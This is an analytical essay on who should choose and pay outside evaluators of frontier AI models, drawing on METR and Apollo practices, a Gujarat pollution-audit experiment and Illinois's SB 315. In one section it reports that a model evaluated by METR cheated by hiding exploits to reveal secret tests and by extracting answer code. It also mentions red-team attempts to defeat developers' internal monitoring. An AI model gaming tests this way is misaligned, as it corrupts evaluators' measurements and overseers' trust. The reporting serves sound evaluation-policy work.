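# Who should choose and pay the independent evaluators of frontier AI models

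## Who evaluates frontier models today, and who pays them

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train and release frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Before releasing a model, a developer tests what it can do, for example whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The developer then publishes some of the results in a system card, a document on the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Developers also let outside organisations, known as evaluators, run their own tests or check the developers' work.

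The case for outside evaluators is that the public can't see enough to judge whether frontier models are safe. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that disclosure alone cannot solve this, because many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, accepts outside assessment "where appropriate" to confirm claims about critical capabilities and safeguards, add methodological independence and supplement a developer's expertise.

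Nearly all of this work depends on the developer's consent. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a study of private bodies that might check AI companies, describes a market in which frontier companies choose and pay for their own evaluations, mostly by opting in to them or requesting them. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. This is why some proposals would have someone else, such as a regulator, a common fund or an insurer, choose the evaluators, pay them, or both.

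### Evaluations and audits

An evaluation tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can get out of it despite its safeguards. An audit checks a developer's claims, practices or legal compliance against a stated standard, often using non-public information. Writers use these terms loosely. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) treats an audit as a formal process built on one or more evaluations. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses "evaluation" for a single test and "assessment" for the broader judgment, which may also draw on documents and interviews.

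The difference matters because a test result does not certify that a system is safe. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute before it took that name in February 2025, says the science is too new for outside evaluations to give confident assurance of safety. Brundage and colleagues want audits that could eventually provide more of that assurance, and they propose four levels. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and think the top two are out of reach for now.

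A second distinction is independent of the first. Buck, a writer from the AI safety group Redwood Research, separates fact generation, which produces new evidence about a model or a company, from evidence analysis, which asks what the available evidence supports. Testing whether a model can write working exploits is fact generation. The non-profit evaluator METR (2026) did evidence analysis when it reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, in a review published in May 2026. Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR read the argument, along with non-public material that Anthropic supplied, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

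Buck doubts that one organisation should necessarily do both jobs, because they require different skills. He also suspects that outsiders will produce only a small part of the facts that matter for judging risk, and that the company will report the rest. If he is right, even a financially independent evaluator would rely largely on the developer's evidence.

Outside evaluators sometimes review a developer's tests instead of running their own. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI trained a copy for harmful uses to estimate the worst a malicious user might achieve in biology and cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), few organisations outside the major laboratories have the infrastructure or expertise for such an experiment, so the company asked outsiders to criticise its methods and results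 instead of repeating the work. It published the recommendations it adopted and explained why it rejected the others.

### One evaluation, from contract to summary

METR's pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model of June 2026, began with a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI has published illustrative excerpts from its contracts with outside testers, though METR's own terms may differ. Under these terms, the evaluator may use its work for non-commercial research and publication if it reveals no confidential information and gets OpenAI's written approval first. Confidential information includes unreleased models, their outputs, and anything the evaluator creates or discovers by using them. A model counts as unreleased if the public cannot yet use it on the proposed date of publication, so the restriction loosens considerably once the model launches.

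METR sorts the information it holds into six levels of confidentiality (*How We Protect Confidential Information*, 2026). At the most restricted end, even within METR, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, when the tests will take place and what the model can do, and they use codenames to discuss it.

OpenAI gave METR remote access to the finished model and to a "railfree" version, and let it read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. OpenAI also gave METR a guide to setting up its coding software for the tests and updated answers to parts of a risk questionnaire.

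METR (2026) then started on its usual set of software tasks, from which it estimates a "time horizon": the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated. In some submissions it hid exploits that revealed a task's secret tests, and in another task it dug out source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected such behaviour more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software, and the estimate came to depend almost entirely on how one scored it:

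| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's own risk policy. It based these conclusions on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared. An evaluation meant to generate facts therefore relied partly on facts from the developer, much as Buck would expect.

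METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before it could publish its summary. In a footnote, METR described an informal understanding that the review concerned confidentiality and intellectual property, and said it had not changed any conclusion, takeaway or tone in response. It also acknowledged there that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It still defended the arrangement as an excellent step forward that lets both sides try out methods without the friction of formal oversight.

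METR disclosed the same approval requirement in its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. After the earlier GPT-5 report, Lucas Sato of METR listed material that the published version left out, including some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and more detail on a checklist of assurances. Sato wrote that none of the redactions affected the conclusions or the tone. That may well be true, but outsiders have no unredacted version to check it against.

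### The four points of control

In this sequence, OpenAI decided, alone or with others, who examined the model, who paid for the examination, what the examiner saw, and what it could publish. Proposals for more independent evaluation differ mainly in which of these decisions they would take away from the developer and who would make them instead.

**Selection** is the decision about which evaluator examines which developer. Evaluators can examine a public model without the developer's invitation, but METR seldom does. The list of past work accompanying METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes 15 model reports from March 2023 to September 2026. Twelve were partnerships with the developer, and the three without company involvement all cover Chinese models, from DeepSeek and the Qwen series. A law that requires an audit can still let the developer choose its auditor.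 *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) quotes the Illinois law SB 315, which requires large developers to "retain a third party" each year to audit their compliance.

**Payment** includes fees and support in kind. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, either as money or as subsidised use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline it. METR takes no compensation for its evaluations, but the approval clause in the GPT-5.6 Sol engagement still bound it. Ending developer-pays, the arrangement in which a developer pays its evaluator directly, would therefore not remove that clause.

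**Access** limits what an evaluator can find. A tester who can only send prompts to a finished model learns little about how a company monitors its own systems, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that most outside evaluations have had no access to developers' live internal systems. METR's list of recent work includes two exceptions, both three-week attempts to defeat internal monitoring, one at Anthropic and one, together with a Redwood Research employee, at OpenAI. Both found new vulnerabilities. METR wrote in its GPT-5.6 Sol summary that an ordinary pre-release evaluation could not establish whether future models were merely learning to evade monitoring, since that would take deep access to internal systems.

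When a developer refuses access, the evaluator must also choose between two flawed ways of rating it, according to Buck. It can assume the worst about whatever the developer withholds, which rewards openness but makes the rating easy to dismiss. Or it can give its best guess, which gives developers a reason to withhold bad news. AI Lab Watch, which rated companies on public information, assumed the worst about Google's security and, by Buck's account, lost credibility with some Google DeepMind staff.

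**Publication** includes the timing and wording of a report as well as permission to release it. The developer has the most control when an evaluator draws a public conclusion from private evidence, because readers cannot check the underlying evidence. Buck calls this practice "evidence-laundering", though not as an insult. In METR's contract with OpenAI, these were the conclusions that the company could have blocked. Brundage and colleagues find that developers usually grant non-public access through individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

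### Evaluators and their policies on developers' money

Evaluators fall into three broad groups: non-profits, companies and government institutes. They disagree about payment, and the disagreement does not simply follow legal form.

METR is a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents. It is funded mainly by donations, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. It does accept free use of the companies' models, in amounts it calls significant, for evaluations, research and engineering. METR says independent funding helps keep its research accurate and is crucial to its freedom to choose what to study.

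Other non-profits sell their services. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI and measures models' abilities, does paid work for industry and aims to charge at least as much as commercial consultants to avoid accidentally subsidising its partners. It puts any profit back into its mission and promises to disclose research sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry. It also holds semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio, which gives it a financial interest in the industry that rules about fees would not cover.

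Apollo Research, best known for testing whether models deceive their overseers, is the leading example of an evaluator run as a company. In January 2026 it announced that it would leave its fiscal sponsor and become a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose. Its payment policy is nearly the reverse of METR's. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo Research generally asks those who commission its work to pay a fair market price, as in larger and older industries, until better mechanisms become practical. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a developer stay out of that developer's evaluation.

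These rules address the crude case of a developer buying a particular result, but they do not remove the evaluator's interest in winning the next contract. METR's policy removes the fee but leaves METR dependent on donors and, for its tools, on free tokens from developers.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It reports £66 million in funding per financial year and priority use of public supercomputers. It tests leading models before and after release, and describes its early access as part of close collaboration with the companies. Its public account of its resources mentions neither fees from developers nor a policy on charging them. The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Public money also reaches private evaluators such as METR, which names AISI among its supporters.

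### Tracing evaluations to their funders

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, provides the broadest count so far of who carries out and funds these evaluations. It matched each of the 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models to the organisation that carried it out, and then to that organisation's funders. Developers had done 68% of the evaluations internally, which leaves at most about 166 done by anyone else.

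The researchers describe the visible group of outside evaluators as small. The same evaluators recur across developers, and some receive funding from developers they help to evaluate. A small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources repeatedly funds them. The researchers compared this concentration with what chance allocation of funding would produce and found it significantly greater. A developer that shops around for an evaluator therefore has few to choose from, and evaluators that look separate may share a funder.

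The percentages are based on a count of citations, which gives a quick benchmark the same weight as a month of expert testing. Because developers write the system cards, the count omits evaluations they chose not to cite, as well as uninvited work such as METR's on DeepSeek. The researchers could trace only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose, so the map may miss financial ties and cannot show that none exist.

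Evaluation reports have disclosed little about how evaluators were chosen and who paid them. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025 on how fully they gave the context of the work, from 0 for nothing to 2 for a comprehensive account. The average score for selection and payment was 0.15. Three reports, all developers' own papers, scored 1, and the other 17 scored 0, including every report from METR, Apollo and AISI. A zero reflects missing disclosure and is not evidence of a conflict of interest, and METR has since added notes on independence to its reports on OpenAI's models. But contracts can limit what evaluators disclose. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published require an evaluator to keep the terms of the agreement confidential.

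## Why developer choice and payment may bias findings

METR took no money from OpenAI to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI says that what it pays other assessors never depends on their results. One can accept both statements and still expect outside evaluations to be too kind to developers. The argument runs like this:

1. Evaluators want future work from developers, or future access to their models.
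2. Developers control both.
3. Developers prefer favourable findings.
4. Outsiders cannot easily tell a careful evaluation from a lenient one.
5. Findings therefore drift towards leniency.

Findings can be biased without anyone lying. An evaluator decides which tests to run, how hard to push a model to misbehave, what counts as a failure and how to word the summary, and small choices in the developer's favour at each step add up. Developers can also bias findings by inviting back evaluators whose methods happen to give milder results, even if no evaluator changes its behaviour. Changing who pays doesn't prevent this selection if the developer still chooses the evaluator.

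### How well the premises hold

Evaluators that depend on fees want future work. METR refuses fees, but most of its model evaluations still depend on the developers' goodwill. Brundage and colleagues think evaluators in this position may feel implicit pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that could lead developers to deny them access to the next model. For the same reason, they think it is not enough to make payment independent of the result.

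METR's public criticism of Anthropic's risk report is some evidence that an evaluator can resist this pressure. But readers can't tell from published criticism what an evaluator softened or decided not to look into. The pressure is absent only for evaluators who want nothing more from the developer, such as an academic who tests a public model once.

Developers' control also has limits. Anyone can test a public model, and a developer with few qualified evaluators to choose from cannot easily replace one it dislikes, though it can usually forgo external evaluation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI restricts that option. According to Brundage and colleagues, it requires companies that sign it to undergo independent external evaluation if they can find qualified assessors. However, signing is voluntary, and the companies still look for the assessors themselves.

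Developers may benefit from alarming findings, so the weakest premise in the case for bias is that they prefer favourable ones. A report that a model can scheme or break into networks suggests that the model is risky, but it also makes the product look impressive. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that results showing worrying levels of scheming and planning support OpenAI's claim to be on track towards artificial general intelligence. He writes that developers can boost such results through the access they grant and what they feature in system cards. Evaluators also have a reason to go along with this, because dramatic capabilities attract press coverage.

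Leicht supports this with an argument rather than a count of cases, but the argument is plausible enough to change the conclusion. Developers want findings they can use. An alarming capability result can bring useful publicity as long as it doesn't delay the release, but a finding that the safeguards don't work or that the company's risk report is wrong brings none. The pressure towards leniency is therefore probably strongest on judgments about safeguards, company practices and readiness for release. On raw capability, it may be weak, or the pressure may even favour alarming results. If a law made release depend on capability results, alarming ones could delay it, and this exception would probably shrink.

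Developers also have good reasons to want bad news in private. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside specialists who design tests for a developer's internal use, such as biosecurity experts who can spot risks that AI researchers would miss. A company trying to find its own weak points gains nothing from falsely favorable findings. But Brundage and colleagues note that public reports of safety incidents can set off a media backlash, which gives assessors a reason to soften critical conclusions when their findings will be published.

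Outsiders struggle to judge the quality of an evaluation. According to the Frontier Model Forum, to repeat another team's tests, an assessor may need a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation, including the exact prompts and scoring rules, and this is often difficult to arrange. Results can also shift with small changes in a prompt. If METR had published only the most convenient of its time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, few readers could have objected. Outsiders can judge better once a model is public and they can run their own tests, but that does not help them judge a company's internal safeguards.

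### The Gujarat experiment

The premises make leniency likely, but they don't show how large the effect is or whether changing the arrangements would remove it. The best evidence on both questions comes from a two-year experiment on factory pollution audits in the western Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's environmental regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

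Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to both the plant and the regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to be recertified every two years and could not audit the same plant more than three years running, and the regulator could strike them off for false reports.

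These safeguards did not produce honest audits. Plants that hired their own auditors reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, roughly 480 US dollars at the time. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were evidently skipping measurements, and the regulator trusted the reports so little that its reviews of them were mostly a formality.

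The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, which was enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
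- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of each auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average fee at 45,000.

The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineering colleges also re-checked a sample of these plants without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

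The old system was largely corrupt. For suspended particulate matter, an air pollutant, auditors reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, while the re-checks found 59% above it. The false readings clustered just under the limit, where they would show compliance without attracting attention.

| Measure | Plants hired their own auditors | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
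| Particulate readings in the same range, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Gap between reported and re-checked compliance, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | about 5 percentage points |
| Readings within the limit in a survey about six months after the last audits | 57% | 60% (not a statistically significant difference) |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but a remaining cluster of reports just under the particulate limit shows that some continued. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at the plants in the new system. This is the most useful result for the argument about incentives, because it compares the same firms and so cannot be due to better auditors signing up for the new system.

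Plants responded by polluting less. In the later survey, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, mostly because of less water pollution. The drop in air pollution was small and could have been chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for some of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

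The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions in pollution, but many stayed over the limit, so the share of readings within it barely rose. These plants had the most to fear from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities over 70% of the time when its own inspections found pollution at more than ten times the limit, compared with under 10% of the time for readings less than one and a half times the limit.

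Duflo and colleagues estimate the reform's costs at 1,300 US dollars per plant and its benefits at 7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that the effect might fade over a longer period, for example if the people doing the re-checks began to collude with the auditors.

### Four changes at once

The Gujarat experiment cannot prove that someone other than the developer should choose and pay evaluators, because it made four changes at once. The sample was too small to test each change separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of them would work alone. Without re-checks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee, or pass some of it back to the plant, and keep inventing readings. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would help an auditor get rehired even with re-checks. And an assigned auditor could not do the job properly for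 a fee below the cost of sampling.

The study has some evidence that suggests checking auditors' work and rewarding accuracy helped, but no similar evidence for random assignment or the central pool, which matter most here. At the start of the second year, just as the accuracy bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. Auditors whose work had recently been re-checked also reported more accurately at plants in the old system, presumably because they realised that re-checks could happen there too. Neither comparison was randomised. If a reform of AI evaluation copied only the central pool, it would rely on a part whose separate effect nobody measured.

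### From smokestacks to AI models

Measuring AI models differs from measuring pollution in ways that affect each part of the Gujarat package.

Re-checks worked because the regulator had fixed legal limits and both sets of inspectors used the same standard procedures. When an auditor reported 140 milligrams of particulates and the college found 300, the difference cast doubt on the auditor's reading. By contrast, the Frontier Model Forum points out that there are no technical standards for evaluating frontier AI capabilities, and that assessors structure their research differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Two honest evaluators could therefore disagree widely, and a bonus for matching the second evaluator's results might reward conformity instead of accuracy. Re-checks would be most informative for narrow, repeatable tests, and least informative for judgments such as whether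 a company's evidence supports its claims about risk.

Random assignment requires auditors who can do each other's work. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the first year of the study, and more of them volunteered than the experiment needed. AI evaluators are few and specialised. An organisation that tests for deception cannot simply take over a biosecurity evaluation. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where an auditor must invest in learning a client's affairs. That would probably apply to an evaluator that needs to understand a developer's monitoring systems.

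Even if a fund assigned and paid evaluators, they would still have a reason to stay on good terms with the developer if it controlled their access. An AI evaluator may need an unreleased model, technical help, internal documents and staff interviews. Auditors in Gujarat needed only to enter the plant and reach the chimney and waste pipe, but plants still knew the audit date in advance and could run their pollution controls harder that day.

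The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that punished high pollution readings. More accurate AI evaluations might not change what developers do unless a bad result hurts their sales, insurance terms, reputation or legal position.

Nobody knows how biased AI evaluations are now. Gujarat's auditors were making up numbers on a large scale, so there was a lot of room for improvement. Nothing suggests that METR, Apollo Research or the government institutes do anything similar, so the 80% figure cannot serve as a forecast for AI. The experiment does show that being chosen and paid by the audited firm can corrupt an auditor's results even with certification, rotation and the threat of being struck off.

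### Evidence on the payer alone

Clothing brands and other companies often send auditors to their suppliers' factories to check for child labour, unsafe buildings and unpaid wages. Sometimes the brand pays for the audit and sometimes the factory does, so researchers can study the effect of who pays with fewer of the other changes that were made alongside payment in Gujarat.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did, an average of 5.9 instead of 6.5. The statistical model adjusted for permanent differences between factories, so the result does not simply reflect better factories paying for their own audits.

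The study was observational and included payment only as a control variable. Without re-checks, it cannot show whether auditors overlooked violations or there were fewer to find. The researchers report that the brands nearly always decided who would pay, and their interviews suggested that this decision did not depend on a factory's record. This makes it less likely, but still possible, that there were fewer violations to find.

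An 8% difference is modest compared with the Gujarat results. The two studies measure different things, and one company conducted all the factory audits and may have held its staff to the same standard whoever paid. Still, the comparison is a reason not to expect too much from changing only who pays.

Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia that compared credit ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the rated companies and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, as the argument about future work would predict.

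Evaluators who take no fee may still be biased by working repeatedly with the same developer. In the factory study, audits found 4% fewer violations when the team included someone who had audited that factory before, even after the researchers allowed for the tendency of violations to fall with each successive audit. Short and colleagues had expected this because returning auditors may grow too friendly with managers and tend to look again at whatever they noticed last time, neither of which depends on who pays. An AI evaluator that works with the same developer on model after model could have the same blind spots, though it would also learn a great deal about the developer's systems that a newcomer would miss.

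### Reputation as a check on evaluators

Defenders of the present system can reply that evaluators have a commercial reason not to be lenient. A developer commissions an outside evaluation partly so that others will believe its safety claims, and an endorsement from an evaluator known to be lenient would persuade few people. METR and its peers depend heavily on their credibility, and could lose it if they were caught covering up a developer's problems even once.

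If the developer is the customer, a reputation for being easy to deal with may bring an evaluator more work than a reputation for rigour. Which reputation brings more work depends on whether the public, regulators and buyers can tell good evaluators from bad ones and act on what they know.

In a companion paper, *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured the accuracy of 17 auditors hired by the Gujarat plants they audited. Fifteen of them reported less pollution, on average, than the re-checks found, and for seven the gap was too large to put down to chance. A few auditors were close to accurate, while the worst understated pollution by one and a half standard deviations.

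The accurate auditors stayed in business even though most clients wanted inaccurate reports. They seem to have charged more, too. Auditors at the 75th percentile of accuracy charged 12% more than those at the 25th, though with only 17 auditors that difference could be chance. Their clients also received 22% fewer costly sanctions, such as closure orders or disconnected utilities. Duflo and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that cleaner plants hired reputable auditors to signal to the regulator that they would comply. That signal works only if the regulator can tell good auditors from bad, and the head of the regulator said it could.

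Reputation therefore supported a niche for honest auditors, but the market as a whole stayed unreliable. The AI equivalent would be a careful developer hiring a demanding evaluator to show that it is careful, while a careless one hires a more lenient evaluator or none at all. That would help people identify the careful developer but tell them little about the careless one, which most needs scrutiny. The signal is also weaker if readers can't find out how a developer chose its evaluator, and the reports that Staufer and colleagues scored almost never disclosed this.

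AI has only a handful of well-known evaluators, which might help limit this bias. Duflo and colleagues observe that auditors may have better incentives in concentrated markets, where each has more reputation to lose. But they add that recent American experience shows concentration is not enough without regulatory oversight.

### Whether developers know best

Developers have a more practical case for keeping control. The Frontier Model Forum says developers may engage outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", based on the model, how people will use it, the assessor's qualifications and the risk.

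Much of this is sensible. A company's own staff know its systems best and can tell when a model is approaching a dangerous threshold. An outside review of a test's design is most useful while the developer can still change the design. A model far below any threshold may need only a light check, and a full assessment would occupy scarce experts who could do more good elsewhere. The Forum also warns that outside methods vary in quality and that developers need to select assessors carefully. Some assessors may not be able to keep dangerous information secure.

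Whoever decides the scope of an evaluation needs the developer's knowledge, but that doesn't mean the developer should have the final say. A company that knows where its model is weak can direct evaluators towards those weaknesses or away from them. Outsiders cannot easily tell which it did, because the company holds the information they would need to check. Having the developer propose the scope and someone else approve it would keep much of the benefit of the developer's knowledge, though it would cause some delay and require sharing sensitive details more widely.

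The Forum lists independence of judgment among the features of an effective assessment. It says little about money, mentioning "sustainable funding models" only as a topic for future work. Its report describes current practice among its member companies and is not meant to answer the conflict-of-interest argument.

### Alternatives to payment by the developer

Auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they examine may become biased, perhaps unconsciously. In an appendix on the risks of having the audited company pay, Brundage and colleagues warn that this competition may turn audits into "rubber stamping", as they believe happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis.

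The appendix lists other possible sources of payment, which could be combined: insurers, regulator-run funding pools, businesses that use AI in high-stakes or regulated sectors, and industry-wide levies run by an industry body or an independent one. Brundage and colleagues think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention because they have more reason to want accurate findings than to please the company. They add that even a small levy might pay for a large expansion of AI auditing.

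However, they recommend none of these models, because there is little evidence on how well any of them works and it is unclear which would suit frontier AI. They call for urgent research and want to see progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026, before the sector grows much larger under the present arrangement. The longer evaluators depend on developers' fees, the harder it will be to move them to another source of funding.

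Some later work has refined the definition of independence but has not tested ways to pay for it. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose scoring audits of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) from 0 to 3 on each of three scales. On the scale for who controls the auditor, a company reviewing itself scores 0 and a separate organisation that the company pays scores 2. A score of 3 requires that another party appoint and pay the auditor, and that the auditor have enforceable rights of access.

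The other two scales concern the audit's tools and evidence. An auditor that uses an AI system built on the same model as the one under examination scores poorly, because the two systems are likely to miss the same faults. An auditor that relies on records the company could have altered also scores poorly. The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores, so an evaluator with a perfect score for appointment and payment would get only a 1 overall if it worked from logs the developer controlled.

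Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how many faults different kinds of audit would catch, using a mathematical model with assumed values. They offer no data on whether evaluators report different findings when someone else pays them.

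## Independence rules for evaluators the developer hires

The mildest reform lets the developer keep choosing and paying its evaluator but restricts the contract between them. Brundage and colleagues point out that financial auditing and European aviation certification already have such rules. A developer and an evaluator could adopt them in their next contract without waiting for a new institution. But each rule helps only to the extent that it removes pressure on the evaluator. Gujarat's auditors also worked under restrictions, and they still made up readings.

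### The Illinois audit

Illinois put some of these rules into law in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The Act covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, each of them must have an outside auditor check every year whether it complies with the Act's requirements on managing and disclosing catastrophic risks. One of these requirements is that the developer follow a safety framework it writes itself.

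The Act's terms on selection and payment are short:

- The developer hires the auditor. The auditor must be competent and have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, but no public body has to approve it.
- Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other.
- The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the audit's results.
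- The audit report must name the staff involved, explain how the auditor manages conflicts of interest, and disclose any conflicts those staff have. The lead auditor must sign it.

The Act sets no limit on how much of an auditor's revenue may come from one developer, and it has no cooling-off period, rotation rule or express ban on consulting. It also doesn't define the "financial interest" it forbids. The audit fee can't count as one, since the Act allows fees, but a large advisory contract or free computing might.

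Enforcement is also uncertain. A developer that fails to get the required audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. For the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The list of penalties doesn't mention hiring an auditor with a conflict of interest, so the attorney general would probably have to argue that such an audit doesn't count as the independent one the Act requires.

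Unlike the Illinois law, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not require audits. The three laws are otherwise similar and share a $500 million revenue threshold (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the California and New York laws generally require developers to assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them. A developer can comply with either law without hiring an auditor, so rules about auditor independence would have nothing to apply to. A federal law could eventually replace the Illinois audit, because the Illinois law allows the state to accept compliance with equivalent federal requirements. One candidate is the FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in Congress that would require audits twice a year.

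### Fees and shares

A ban on payment that depends on results does little to protect an auditor's future contracts, which can be worth far more than the current fee. Suppose a developer pays $1 million for each annual audit and usually keeps its auditor for five years. Under the ban, the auditor receives the first fee whatever it reports, but a harsh report in the first year could still cost it the other $4 million.

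A five-year contract that the developer could not end early would remove most of that threat until the last year or so. It would also keep the same people evaluating the same company for longer, which may make them less alert, as the factory audits suggested. If the developer can cancel the contract at will, even the current fee is at some risk.

The ban on financial interests deals with a different motive. An auditor that owns part of a developer loses money if its report lowers the developer's value, even if it never expects to work for the developer again. The same is true of the auditor's staff. An employee who used to work for the developer and still holds $2 million of its shares would lose $100,000 if a critical report cut the share price by 5%.

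Financial conflicts of interest are common because many frontier AI experts have worked for the companies and hold their shares. Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding all of these experts would leave too few qualified auditors. They would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but let others on the team own shares if they disclosed them. Apollo Research has a stricter policy that excludes staff who own such shares altogether.

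Former employees of a private developer may be unable to sell their shares at short notice, and people who own index funds may hold a small stake in a developer without having chosen to. Brundage and colleagues suggest adapting existing rules on auditors' investments to indirect holdings like those in index funds. A sensible rule would probably ignore a tiny holding in a broad fund but not a former employee's unsold shares, which may be most of what that person owns.

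The Illinois Act leaves two gaps. It bars a financial interest between the developer and the "third party", which most naturally means the audit organisation. For the organisation's staff, it only requires the report to disclose conflicts of interest. On that reading, an auditor's employee could own shares in the developer and still work on the audit. The ban also covers only the two parties to the contract, so it would allow someone who left one developer with shares to audit its main rival. That person might gain from a harsh report, and this bias would make the audit as unreliable as a lenient one.

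### Revenue limits with four or five clients

A limit on the share of an evaluator's revenue that comes from any one client is meant to make losing that client bearable. Brundage and colleagues report that other professions typically set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but they doubt that these figures would suit frontier AI, where there are few companies to audit.

If an evaluator's only income is $2 million a year from each of five frontier developers, each client provides 20% of its revenue, which breaks both limits. To get each client down to 15%, the evaluator needs about $3.3 million a year from other sources, bringing its total revenue to about $13.3 million. To get each down to 10%, it needs $10 million from other sources, as much as the five developers pay it combined.

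| Frontier clients, paying equal fees | Share from each with no other income | Other income needed for a 15% limit | Other income needed for a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 25% | 40% of total revenue | 60% of total revenue |
| Five | 20% | 25% of total revenue | 50% of total revenue |

These are the most favourable cases because they assume that developers buy equal amounts of work, which they rarely do. If one client paid $4 million, the evaluator would need nearly $27 million in total revenue to keep that client within the 15% limit.

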